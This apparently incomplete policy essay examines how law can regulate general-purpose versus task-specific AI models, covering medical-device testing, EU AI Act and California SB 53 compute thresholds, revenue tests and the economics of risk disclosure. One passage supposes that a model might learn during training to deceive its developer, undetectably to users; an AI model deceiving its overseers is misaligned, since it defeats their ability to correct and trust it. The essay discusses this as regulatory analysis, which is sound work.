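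That early version of MAI-DxO diagnosed 85% of the cases correctly, compared with about 20% for 21 doctors. But The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* noted that the doctors could not use search engines or textbooks or consult colleagues. A study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026 made a fairer comparison. On very hard cases from the same journal, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

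These results are good evidence that the system can diagnose. They also matter to a regulator weighing benefits against risks, because keeping an accurate system off the market could leave some illnesses undetected. But the comparison with generalists overstates that harm for the hardest cases, because many of those patients would see a specialist.

The results are much weaker evidence of how well a chatbot would help someone who asks about a symptom at home. The case file in the test supplied accurate findings, whereas a patient may leave out the most important symptom. The journal's cases also involved patients with unusual conditions, so accuracy on them does not show how often the system would alarm healthy people. To learn whether patients recover sooner, researchers would have to follow real patients, as the Swedish mammography trial did. The scores also apply only to MAI-DxO as a whole,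 so a regulator could not transfer them to ChatGPT Health, or even to the same language model without Microsoft's additions.

### Testing without a single set of correct answers

Developers of general-purpose models have no equivalent of the biopsies that ScreenPoint used to check Transpara, and instead test broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions. Wang and colleagues warn that these questions seldom resemble the work people give the models, so a high score is weak evidence that a model will do a particular task well.

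The difficulty remains when a company builds a medical product on such a model. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), generative devices differ from others because they may accept open-ended inputs, perform several subtasks and produce different outputs from similar inputs. Two different replies to a worried patient might both be acceptable, and an evaluator would have to judge the wording, the tone and what each reply left out.

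The FDA's discussion paper explores competency assessment, a method borrowed from the training of doctors, who, like general-purpose models, perform many different tasks. A maker would first test the finished product on standard sets of problems, then confirm the results under clinical conditions. For instance, it could run the product alongside doctors without letting it affect care, or have actors play patients. The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

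Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, finds a gap in this plan. Before testing a device, its maker normally uses the design requirements to set the results it must achieve. The FDA does not explain how to write such requirements for a product whose outputs vary and which may change continually. Lenz also observes that the FDA has previously allowed for a similar trade, accepting less certainty early on in exchange for monitoring later, but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

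The analogy with doctors also has limits. A medical exam tests only a small part of what a doctor needs to know, but examiners know from long experience how people who pass it go on to perform. Regulators have little such experience with language models, whose strengths and weaknesses may be distributed quite differently from those of people.

### Changing models and overlapping regulators

Even a sound test result can become outdated. Application builders change a model's behaviour through fine-tuning and standing instructions, and users change it again with each prompt. Wang and colleagues note that the same model can behave markedly differently on what seems to be the same task. A test of the base model cannot cover all these variations, and a test of the finished product covers only the version tested.

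ScreenPoint decides when to alter Transpara's algorithms, but a company that builds on another developer's model may not control when its product changes, because it depends on that developer's updates. An update could affect which questions the model refuses to answer or how it formats a dose. According to the law firm Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), device makers may have limited access to proprietary information about the underlying model. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA has asked how device makers should detect such changes. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* finds that the general abilities of these models conflict with the European Medical Device Regulation's approach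 to risk, which requires a provider to define and estimate the risks of its device.

One base model can also be subject to several regulators at once. Suppose one company uses it to advise patients, another to assess loan applications and a third to rank job candidates. A device regulator would want evidence that the medical advice is correct. A credit regulator would ask whether the lender can give specific reasons for a refusal, and an equality authority would ask whether the ranking disadvantages women. All three might request information about the same training data, but none would be responsible for the model as a whole.

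The FDA has proposed a way to reduce this duplication within medicine. A developer could voluntarily file confidential information about its model with the agency, and device makers could, with permission, refer to that file in their applications. Covington stresses that the manufacturer would still have to evaluate its finished device. Although the arrangement would not help a bank supervisor, Wang and colleagues advise against a single AI framework for all fields, because each field has its own experts and its own tolerance for risk.

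### Why common kinds of regulation need a known function

*Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) compares a general-purpose model to a Swiss army knife. A surgeon's scalpel has one use, so a standard-setter can specify its handle and who may use it, but nobody can write an equally precise rule for a tool whose maker has not foreseen all its uses.

They apply this point to two common kinds of regulation. The first is prescriptive rules, which dictate how a firm must design or operate something, such as which type of algorithm it may use. To write such a rule, a regulator must know which designs lead to which harms, and this depends on how the model is used. The technical details also vary too much for such rules, because developers arrange neural networks in many ways and small changes in the data or hardware can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably.

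Performance standards set a result and let the firm choose the design that achieves it. They are more flexible, but the regulator still has to specify and measure that result. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a restaurant that uses a model to take orders. A standard might require a certain accuracy in taking orders. If customers start asking the model about life-threatening allergies, the standard no longer covers the model's most dangerous use. Coglianese and Crum accept performance standards where a company confines a general model to a narrow job, such as checking legal citations.

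Their alternative is management-based regulation, which obliges a firm to manage its own risks and lets others check that it does. Food safety law works partly this way, since food processors have to identify the hazards in their own production lines. For a general-purpose model, the approach would involve these steps:

1. The developer studies the range of likely uses and writes a plan for identifying and monitoring the risks.
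2. It sets up procedures to control them, such as audits and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.
3. It tells users about known problems and gives them a way to report new ones.
4. It revises the model or the plan in response, and documents the changes.
5. Government inspectors or independent auditors check both the plan and whether the firm follows it.

Coglianese and Crum would require closer scrutiny of more capable models and riskier settings. The regulator would not need to predict every use or understand every model in detail, because the developer is better placed to do so. Coglianese and Crum present this as the most realistic preventive approach and would combine it with disclosure and liability.

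The proposal leaves open the hardest judgement, which is how much risk to accept. Even a thorough plan can accept too much. Inspectors would also depend on records that the firm produces. Coglianese and Crum add that firms need "the right incentives", and warn that their efforts may slacken without continued attention from the regulator. A regulator without enough skilled staff might end up checking only whether the paperwork exists.

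### Who remains answerable under existing law

People who would regulate only the uses of AI can reasonably reply to much of this that most law governs conduct and its consequences, whatever technology is involved. A doctor who harms a patient through careless treatment is responsible whether the bad advice came from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague. A bank has to give its reasons for refusing a loan whichever model it used. *Comparative evaluation of multimodal large language models for diagnostic accuracy*, a study of chatbots that read children's heart traces, likewise argues that final responsibility should stay with the clinician and the institution.

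Laws that regulate effects are also harder to evade. Wang and colleagues cite the EU's rules on genetically modified crops, which apply to a particular laboratory technique. Seed producers avoided the rules by modifying crops with chemicals and radiation, which cause random genetic changes. A law about the crops' effects would have covered both methods.

The reply works well where a professional or company owes a duty to the person affected and can check the model's output. For example, a lawyer can look up a suspicious citation before filing it. The duty also gives hospitals and banks a reason to demand evidence from their suppliers.

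The case for holding professional users responsible is weaker where they cannot do the checking. In October 2026, groups representing healthcare providers asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The groups have an obvious interest in shifting responsibility, but their practical point is sound. If a model makes the same rare error in hundreds of hospitals, each may see a single case and treat it as bad luck, while the developer could notice the pattern if it received the reports.

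A patient who consults a chatbot at home has no doctor to hold accountable. General consumer and liability law may still apply, but no professional checks the advice before the patient acts on it. *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026), from the libertarian magazine Reason, welcomes the freedom this gives to new services such as Doctronic, which offers prescription refills for $4. It notes that the FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine. State boards do, but they license people rather than software. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts also question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job.

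Whether this gap does more harm than good depends on what the patient would otherwise have done. Accurate free advice could greatly help someone who cannot afford a doctor, and the diagnostic studies make that more plausible. Martin and Peile worry about the same people, because they have the strongest financial reason to believe a chatbot that wrongly tells them they are well.

### Harms that belong to no sector

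Existing duties on professionals offer the least protection against deliberate misuse. Someone who asks a model for help breaking into computer networks has no professional licence that a regulator could revoke. Criminal law can punish the attack afterwards if the police find the attacker. A health regulator can do no more than require hospitals to protect their own networks.

Biological weapons are a partial exception, because governments already control dangerous materials and supervise the laboratories that handle them. Wang and colleagues expect these physical barriers to remain largely intact. They worry that a model could weaken the protection that comes from scarce expertise by making specialist knowledge easier to obtain. Controls on materials would then have to provide more of the protection, and laboratory regulators have no authority over what a chatbot tells the public.

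Wang and colleagues argue for regulating only how models are used, but such catastrophic risks are one of their exceptions. They compare the problem to nuclear safety, where governments set detailed technical rules in advance because a disaster would be irreversible. They also suggest the law could require image generators to block fake sexual images of real people, since anyone can make them cheaply and the harm is immediate. In these cases, the developer is often the only company that can act before the harm occurs, because it decides what the model will refuse to do and who can use it.

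## How the law can tell the two kinds of model apart

A law that puts duties on the developers of general-purpose models has to identify those models, and some bills do this badly. Wang and colleagues cite a New York bill that defines AI as a system that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions". That describes a credit-scoring model well, but the bill's provisions on stolen model weights are clearly meant for generative systems. A New Mexico bill has the opposite problem. Its definition covers systems that generate content, yet it would require disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an output. A lender can list the factors in a scoring model, such as income and past defaults, but there is no comparable list for a chatbot trained on text from across the internet.

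Legislators can distinguish general-purpose from task-specific models by the breadth of a model's abilities, the computation used to train it, how people use it, or the size of the company developing it. Most laws combine two or more of these tests.

### Breadth of ability

The EU AI Act defines general-purpose models by their breadth. Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, such a model "displays significant generality", can competently perform many distinct tasks, and can go into a variety of other products. The definition leaves out models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

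Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that keeping a model in-house does not guarantee an exemption. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company can count as placing a model on the market if it uses the model in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others.

California uses a similar definition in SB 53, its law on the most advanced models, enacted in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "foundation model" as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The definition therefore depends on how the developer built the model as well as what it can do.

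Neither definition specifies how many tasks count as a wide range or how well the model must perform them. The European Commission decided that it could not write a precise list of abilities, and its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers a simpler check. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The Commission included language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

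The Commission had proposed 10^22 in its draft, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). It raised the figure after concluding that several of the smaller models it had used as examples were non-commercial research projects and did not represent the models the Act was meant to cover. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that the research group Epoch AI had found at least 201 models above the final figure and another 126 that might exceed it.

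Some narrow models pass this check. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of a speech transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP. It passes because it generates text, but the Commission does not consider it general-purpose if transcription is all it does competently. The same applies to a model that only composes songs from lyrics. Conversely, a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can, in exceptional cases, qualify as general-purpose if its abilities are broad enough. Developers of borderline models still have to make a judgement, and the guidelines do not bind the EU's Court of Justice, which has the final say.

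### Training computation

Training computation matters more for identifying the most powerful general-purpose models. The EU imposes extra duties on models with "systemic risk". These include any model with "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent.

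California's threshold is ten times higher. SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The same figure appeared in a US executive order of October 2023 (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024, *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*). President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

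Anyone who knows a language model's size and the amount of text in its training data can estimate the computation with a standard formula:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are mostly the model's weights, and a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model uses each parameter in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. The training algorithm then uses about four more operations to calculate how to adjust that parameter.

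Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 110 billion parameters to reach 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, and about 1.1 trillion to reach 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold for a frontier model. With 400 billion parameters, it would take 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the EU would presume that it poses a systemic risk, but California's SB 53 would not apply. A smaller model that falls below both thresholds can still be a general-purpose model in the EU if it generates text and has broad abilities.

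The formula covers only the first stage of training. Ball and Ramakrishnan reported in 2025 that, according to industry observers, later stages used 10 to 20% of a model's total training computation, and that many expected the share to rise. If later stages used 20%, the smaller model's total would be 7.9 × 10^24, still below the EU threshold of 10^25. If they used about 37%, the total would reach the threshold. The smaller model's legal status could therefore depend on training that the formula leaves out.

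Developers and regulators also have to agree on which computation counts toward the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether to include the computation used to generate artificial training data, to repeat part of a failed run, or to try a technique that did not work. Two states with the same threshold could answer these questions differently and so disagree about whether it covers a particular model. A developer might also choose its accounting method to stay just below the threshold.

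Despite these problems, computation has practical advantages. It combines a model's size and the quantity of its training data in one number. Developers can estimate that number before training begins, when they can't yet know exactly what the finished model will be able to do. The Commission calls computation an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but thinks a criterion that includes it is the most suitable approach at present.

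The main weakness of a threshold for training computation is that developers have found other ways to improve models. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, learned through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering, and it did better on many tasks when it had more computing time to do so. The threshold doesn't count that time. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the much smaller o1-mini was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, yet it could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics.

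A fixed threshold can also cover too many models as computing gets cheaper. In 2024, Smith and colleagues wrote that the EU's 10^25 threshold captured OpenAI's GPT-4 and possibly Google's Gemini. By April 2026, dozens of models were expected to pass it within months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. An internal note listed a review among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but the threshold in the official text of July 2026 was still 10^25.

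The definition of high-impact capabilities changes as the best models improve, so a model can pass the threshold of 10^25 training operations and still be far behind them. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue in the notification that the model does not belong in the category. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply. Because this procedure corrects mistakes one model at a time, the Commission's workload will grow as more models pass the threshold. California instead requires its Department of Technology to advise the legislature by January 2027, and every year after that, on whether to update the definitions themselves.

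### Use

A law can also base its rules only on what people do with a model, not on how it works. The AI Act does this for AI products, alongside its rules for general-purpose models. Gstrein and colleagues describe its four levels of risk. The Act bans some uses, sets strict requirements for high-risk uses, requires some transparency for limited-risk uses, and adds no specific duties for the rest. As in medical device law, the relevant use is the intended purpose.

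A test based on how a model is used does not separate the two kinds. In the EU, software that ranks job applicants is high-risk whether its maker trained a small model for that task or adapted a general-purpose one. Smith and colleagues point out that in the second case, the rules for high-risk uses and the rules for general-purpose models can both apply. Applying the same use test to both kinds of model is an advantage where the harm comes from the use, because a rejected applicant has the same interest in a fair decision either way.

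But a broad definition of the use can cover trivial activities. The Texas bill HB 1709, for example, treated anything with a material effect on access to a job or service as a decision that needed an assessment. On Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, an employer might have had to assess the risks of advertising a job on social media, because the platform's algorithm influences who sees the advertisement, or of asking a language model to help write the job description. A court could have rejected these readings as absurd, and a bill limited to final decisions would mostly have avoided them. Still, Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that the paperwork would discourage companies from trying new uses or leave senior managers to decide on every one.

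A use test misses dangers that arise before anyone uses the model. A model might learn during training to deceive its developer, or a thief might steal its weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that users usually cannot detect a model's tendency to deceive and may be deceived by it. The test can also miss a common use that the developer disclaims, as OpenAI disclaims diagnosis by ChatGPT Health.

### Size of the company

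SB 53 combines a computing threshold with a financial one. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained or started to train a frontier model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller companies that train frontier models have fewer duties.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. A spending test can cover young companies that a revenue test would miss. A start-up with $2 billion from investors and almost no sales would meet the spending test if it put most of the money into such research, but it would not be a large developer under California's revenue test.

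A company's size alone is a poor guide to the kind of model it makes. A large bank may earn billions but train only a scoring model. California avoids covering such a bank by first requiring that the company have a frontier model. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only research on models meant to perform "a wide range of intellectual tasks". Both tests therefore depend on a judgement about breadth, even though the threshold is a sum of money.

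A company could try to escape the rules by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. California counts a company's revenue together with its affiliates' revenue, and Ball and Ramakrishnan note that banking, labour and bankruptcy law have long dealt with similar tricks. They expect evasion to be easy to spot because so few companies work at the frontier. Small companies with dangerous models are a harder problem. In SB 53, the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose a significant catastrophic risk in future and that it may then need to pass further laws.

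### Four models under the four tests

The table below applies the tests to four examples. The lending model is the 70-billion-parameter model from the calculation above, which a bank has fine-tuned to assess loan applications. The small general-purpose model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. A small company made the biology model for laboratory research and trained it on biological data, using 10^24 FLOP. The biology model cannot write or converse.

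| Model | Breadth of ability | Training computation | Use | Size of company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammogram reader | Narrow | Irrelevant, because the EU and California thresholds apply only to general-purpose models | Medical device law; EU high-risk duties from August 2028 | Not covered, because the work is not general-purpose research |
| General-purpose model adapted for lending | General-purpose, unless fine-tuning has left it with one narrow ability | Above 10^23, below 10^25 and 10^26 | Credit law; EU high-risk duties from December 2027 | Bank not covered; original developer covered if it spends over $1 billion |
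| Small but capable general-purpose model | General-purpose | Above 10^23, below 10^25 and 10^26 | No special rules until someone puts it to a regulated use | Covered if the developer spends over $1 billion; a small start-up is not |
| Specialised biology model | Probably narrow | Irrelevant, as for the mammogram reader | Usually none for pure research | Not covered |

The tests give the same result for the mammogram reader. It is narrow, a regulator already exists for its use, and a rule for general-purpose developers would add nothing. The result would not change if its maker used a hundred times more computation.

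The lending model shows why a law may need more than one test. Credit law governs the bank's decisions, but the bank did not train the original model and may know little about its faults. The EU's rules on general-purpose models require the original developer to give the bank information, while under a law based only on use, the bank would have to negotiate for it.

If the bank fine-tuned this model very heavily, the EU could classify it differently from Wang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues classify a model by its origins, so they would still consider it general-purpose. The EU classifies a model by what it can do, so a model that had lost its other abilities might no longer qualify. The EU's approach makes sense if the concern is misuse, because a model that can only assess loans is of little help to a hacker. Origins matter more if the concern is an undetected fault, which the lending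 model could inherit from the original model.

Whether a company-based law covers the small general-purpose model depends on who made it. A leading developer would have to consider the model along with the rest of its work, but the law would not cover an identical model released by a start-up. The EU could designate the start-up's model as a systemic risk only if its abilities or impact rivalled those of the most advanced models.

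### Narrow models with dangerous abilities

All four tests can miss the biology model, even if it could help someone develop a biological weapon. The EU defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, so a narrow model cannot legally pose a systemic risk, whatever harm it might do. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* describes a duty to assess biological risks, which falls on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. SB 53 has the same gap because its definition of catastrophic risk covers only risks involving frontier models.

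The classification is not entirely certain, because a developer or regulator could argue that a model that performs many different biological tasks has wide-ranging abilities. But the Commission's guidelines place a model made only for weather or physical systems outside the general-purpose category, even at 10^24 FLOP, and a biology model without language looks similar. The Act also excludes AI systems intended purely for scientific research and development, as Gstrein and colleagues explain.

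A model's breadth does not determine how dangerous it is. The drug-discovery system that identified more than 40,000 toxic molecules had a narrow purpose, while many general-purpose models are too weak to help with anything dangerous. Breadth is a reason to regulate the developer because nobody can foresee all the model's uses. There is also reason to regulate the developer of a narrow model if one foreseeable misuse could be catastrophic. The argument for leaving task-specific models to sector rules is weakest for dangerous narrow models, because laboratory regulators control materials and facilities rather than software.

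One answer is a separate test for such models. The US executive order of October 2023 set a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, whether or not they were general-purpose. That threshold ended when the order was revoked.

A law could instead refer directly to dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this would give developers a reason not to look for them, since a company that never tests its model has nothing to declare. A rule based on training data avoids that incentive, because a developer knows what data it used. But such a rule would also cover harmless models of crops or enzymes, so it would suit a light duty, such as registering the model and explaining its safeguards, better than a ban.

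### The objection that general-purpose models are a poor target

Wang and colleagues think searching for a technical definition tends to misdirect regulators. Most task-specific models help someone make a decision, so one set of protections can make sense across many fields. For instance, job applicants and borrowers both benefit from rights to notice, an explanation and freedom from discrimination. General-purpose models have no such common function, which is why Wang and colleagues call rules for all of them broad but shallow.

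Wang and colleagues also expect developers to work around technical definitions, as seed producers did with the EU's rules on genetically modified crops. The producers used chemicals and radiation to make crops that, according to Wang and colleagues, may be as risky as the regulated ones, or more so. They borrow the legal scholar Dan Burk's term "perverse innovations" for inventions that comply with the wording of a rule but defeat its purpose. An AI developer could do something similar by reaching the same ability with less training computation. The o1 models show that this is technically possible, although OpenAI had obvious commercial reasons to build them.

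Wang and colleagues would still allow a technical rule if rules about uses are impractical, the harm is severe and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Rules about uses are impractical for catastrophes, for example, because punishing someone afterwards is not enough. They want evidence that the harm is plausible. As an example of weighing benefits against drawbacks, they cite facial recognition, which some American cities and states have banned because they consider that mass surveillance and wrongful arrests outweigh its security benefits.

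These conditions allow a computing threshold if its purpose is to prevent catastrophic misuse. The benefits could more easily exceed the costs for a light duty, such as reporting test results, than for a licence. The conditions offer less support for the EU's 10^23 figure. Some of the duties that apply at that level, such as having a copyright policy, have little to do with catastrophe, and copyright law already deals with copyright harms.

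The objection is strongest against laws that prescribe how to build a model or how accurate it must be, because the right requirements depend on how the model is used. It is weaker against laws that require disclosure. A legislature doesn't need to know the dangers in advance to require every large developer to report which ones it tested for, and the reports can be much more specific than the law.

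The laws now in force in the EU and California require breadth as well as a minimum amount of computing. They therefore also avoid one problem Wang and colleagues warn about, that a computing threshold alone could cover harmless climate models. Both laws still face the opposite problem, that a threshold would miss harmful systems that take little computing to build, such as misinformation bots. In a footnote, Wang and colleagues attribute both errors to fixed rules in general rather than technical ones in particular. A revenue threshold would have the same problem.

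### The case for regulating large developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan share the doubts about computing thresholds but do not conclude that the law should focus on uses. They point out that some dangers do not come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a powerful training method, or a disloyal employee might sabotage a company's safety systems. A highly capable model with no specialist knowledge of biology could also become more dangerous when combined with a weaker model that has it, and a regulator that examined each model separately might find neither alarming.

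They compare AI developers to banks rather than drug companies. A pill does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve the product. But a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight. AI services resemble the bank's product because developers change them constantly and attackers keep finding new ways around their safeguards.

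Company-based rules would also avoid arguments over what counts as a new model. If a law requires a report for every new release, somebody has to decide whether a small update qualifies. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it has found, and separately when it makes a decision that could substantially increase the risk.

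The proposal largely answers the comparison with genetically modified crops, because a large developer that switches to a different training method remains covered as long as its spending has not changed. It does less to answer the complaint about shallow rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave open what a company-based law would require, which could range from simple disclosure to inspections like those at nuclear power plants.

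Spending is also only a proxy for danger, reliable while dangerous abilities are expensive to develop. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such abilities might spread to many smaller companies. In that case, they suggest restricting the use and possession of powerful models, but they worry about the effect on personal liberty. They are more confident about investing in the defences of critical infrastructure. They admit that they "do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate the remaining risks. They still think the leading companies would need special rules, since new dangers are likely to appear at those companies first.

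SB 53 resembles a compromise that Ball and Ramakrishnan discussed almost three months before California enacted it. A computing threshold determines which companies the law covers, but their duties extend to matters such as security and the internal use of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought such a design could be a sensible intermediate step, although it would keep some drawbacks of a computing threshold. For example, a company that matched the best models using fewer than 10^26 operations would escape SB 53 entirely, however much it earned or spent. Ball and Ramakrishnan also mention laws that would cover a company if it passed either a computing threshold or a spending threshold. Such a law would cover a wealthy developer of efficient models, but a small company with a dangerous biology model would still need a separate rule.

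## Why developers hold back what they know about risks

Before ScreenPoint could sell Transpara, it had to test the model and show the FDA the results. Developers of general-purpose models have more freedom to decide what to test and publish, although laws in the EU and California now limit it. Companies have commercial reasons to keep bad results private. Economists' models of these incentives suggest that a poorly designed disclosure rule can lead firms to test less or speed up a dangerous race.

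### What only the developer can see

A developer can test a model for weeks before the public can use it. In spring 2026 Anthropic used an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to look for security flaws in widely used software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of flaws, many of them critical, that the software's makers did not know about. Until Anthropic chose to announce this, only the company and a few partners could have known how well the model did.

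Near misses are even easier to keep private. If a model gives dangerous instructions to a company tester, or a safeguard stops an attack at the last moment, there is no victim to complain. The duty to report medical device failures to the FDA covers some near misses.

Developers also know how people use their models. *Effective AI regulation requires understanding general-purpose AI* (Brookings, 2024) describes how varied these uses can be in hiring alone. An employer might use a general-purpose model to score job applications or summarise interviewers' notes, while applicants use it to write cover letters and their former managers use it to write references.

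Outsiders can learn something about how people use AI models from surveys, or from public collections of chats, one of which contains 570,000 conversations with ChatGPT. But people seldom admit to malicious or embarrassing uses. The Brookings researchers conclude that only the companies selling access to the models have enough data for a broad picture of how they are used, and that these companies may not want to share it because it gives them a competitive advantage. The companies would also have to protect users' privacy. A developer that lets others download its model knows less, since it has no record of what they do with it on their own computers.

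### When buyers treat silence as bad news

In one classic economic model, firms reveal bad news without any legal duty. For example, suppose four firms sell products with expected harms of 10, 20, 30 and 40 per buyer. All four have tested their products and can prove the results, and buyers know this. If every firm keeps quiet, buyers assume the average harm of 25. The firms with harms of 10 and 20 can then charge more by publishing their results. Buyers work out that the two silent firms must have harms of 30 and 40 and assume an average of 35, so the firm with a harm of 30 publishes too. Buyers can now infer from the last firm's silence that its product is the most harmful. Economists call this unravelling.

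Buyers can safely treat a firm's silence as bad news only if every firm knows how harmful its product is, as Polinsky and Shavell (2010) point out in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. If some firms have not tested, buyers cannot tell whether a silent firm has a bad result or no result, so firms with bad results can stay silent without being identified. An untested firm would like to prove that it is hiding nothing, but Polinsky and Shavell assume that no private auditor could certify this. A government has a better chance of finding out whether a firm is hiding results, because it can demand documents and make people testify under oath.

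According to *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, even a small fraction of buyers who always assume that a product is safe will raise firms' profits and further reduce their incentive to disclose risks.

A developer's silence about a risk is especially hard to interpret when its model has many uses. A hospital that buys a mammogram reader knows the maker should have measured how many cancers it misses, and can ask why if that figure is missing. But nobody could list every test a general-purpose model needs. If its developer publishes nothing about the model's advice on combining medicines, for example, the company may have found a problem or may never have looked.

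### How a disclosure duty can discourage testing

Requiring firms to publish what they find, the obvious remedy, also gives them less reason to look for bad results. Polinsky and Shavell compare compulsory and voluntary disclosure when firms can choose whether to test. The figures below are a simplified illustration of the argument and do not come from their paper.

A product costs nothing to make and is worth 100 to every buyer, but it may harm the person who buys it. The expected harm is either 10 or 40, with equal chance, and only a test can reveal which. The firm does not have to compensate anyone, so buyers will pay 100 minus the harm they expect.

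Under compulsory disclosure, a firm that tests sells at 90 if it finds a harm of 10 and at 60 if it finds a harm of 40, for an average price of 75. A firm that does not test sells at 100 minus the average harm of 25, which is also 75. Testing costs money and does not raise the average price, so it lowers the firm's expected profit.

Now let firms keep quiet, and suppose that 40 firms in every 100 test. About 20 of them find the smaller harm and publish it. The other 20 find the larger harm and say nothing, as do the 60 firms that have not tested. The average harm among the 80 silent firms is:

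(60 × 25 + 20 × 40) ÷ 80 = 28.75

A firm that stays silent can therefore charge 71.25. A firm that tests has a 50% chance of raising its price from 71.25 to 90. Otherwise, it stays silent and loses only the cost of the test. The expected gain from testing is half of 18.75, or 9.375, before subtracting that cost. For the example to be consistent, 40% of firms must be able to test for less than 9.375.

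| Disclosure rule | Price after finding a harm of 10 | Price after finding a harm of 40 | Price without a test | Value of a test before its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory | 90 | 60 | 75 | 0 |
| Voluntary, when 40% of firms test | 90 | 71.25 | 71.25 | 9.375 |

The zero value of testing under the compulsory rule is specific to this example. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, buyers differ in how much they want the product, so a firm that knows the harm can set a better price, and testing is worth something to it even under the compulsory rule. It is still worth less to the firm than under the voluntary rule, and may be worth less to the firm than to society. With a straight-line demand curve, for instance, the firm's gain under compulsory disclosure is half of society's.

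Either voluntary or compulsory disclosure can be better overall. When disclosure is voluntary, firms test more and so publish more good news, but they keep bad news hidden. Compulsory disclosure gives buyers everything that firms know, but firms may know less. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition that determines which effect is larger.

Their model leaves out repairs, which strengthen the case for a duty to disclose. Suppose a firm in the example can spend 20 per unit to reduce the larger harm from 40 to 10, and can prove that it has done so. The repair is worthwhile because it prevents 30 of harm. Under compulsory disclosure, the firm could sell the faulty product at 60 or repair it and keep 90 − 20 = 70. It makes the repair, and the average return from testing rises to 80, so a test is worth 5. Under voluntary disclosure, the firm gets 71.25 by saying nothing but only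 70 by repairing the product. More firms would find it worth testing than under compulsory disclosure, but those that found the fault would not repair it.

A legislature could try to avoid this choice by requiring both testing and disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell note that a government that could perfectly control how much firms test should also make them publish the results. In practice, regulators know too little to specify every useful test. For example, US rules require makers to test bicycle brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one.

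This problem is worse for general-purpose models, which have many more possible faults. A more modest rule could require developers to state which dangers they tested for and which they did not. Readers could then tell whether a company that reported nothing about a danger had tested for it. But in the example, the firm could then no longer hide a bad result by appearing not to have tested, so it would again gain nothing from testing. Regulators may therefore need to require testing as well as disclosure, at least for the most serious dangers.

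Private bargaining does not guarantee the right amount of testing either. Schweizer, in *Incentives to Acquire Information under Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure*, considers somebody who can investigate before negotiating a contract. A person with enough bargaining power investigates too much, whether disclosure is mandatory or voluntary. In other cases, the person has too little incentive to investigate, even if they may keep the findings private.

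### When the developer pays for the harm

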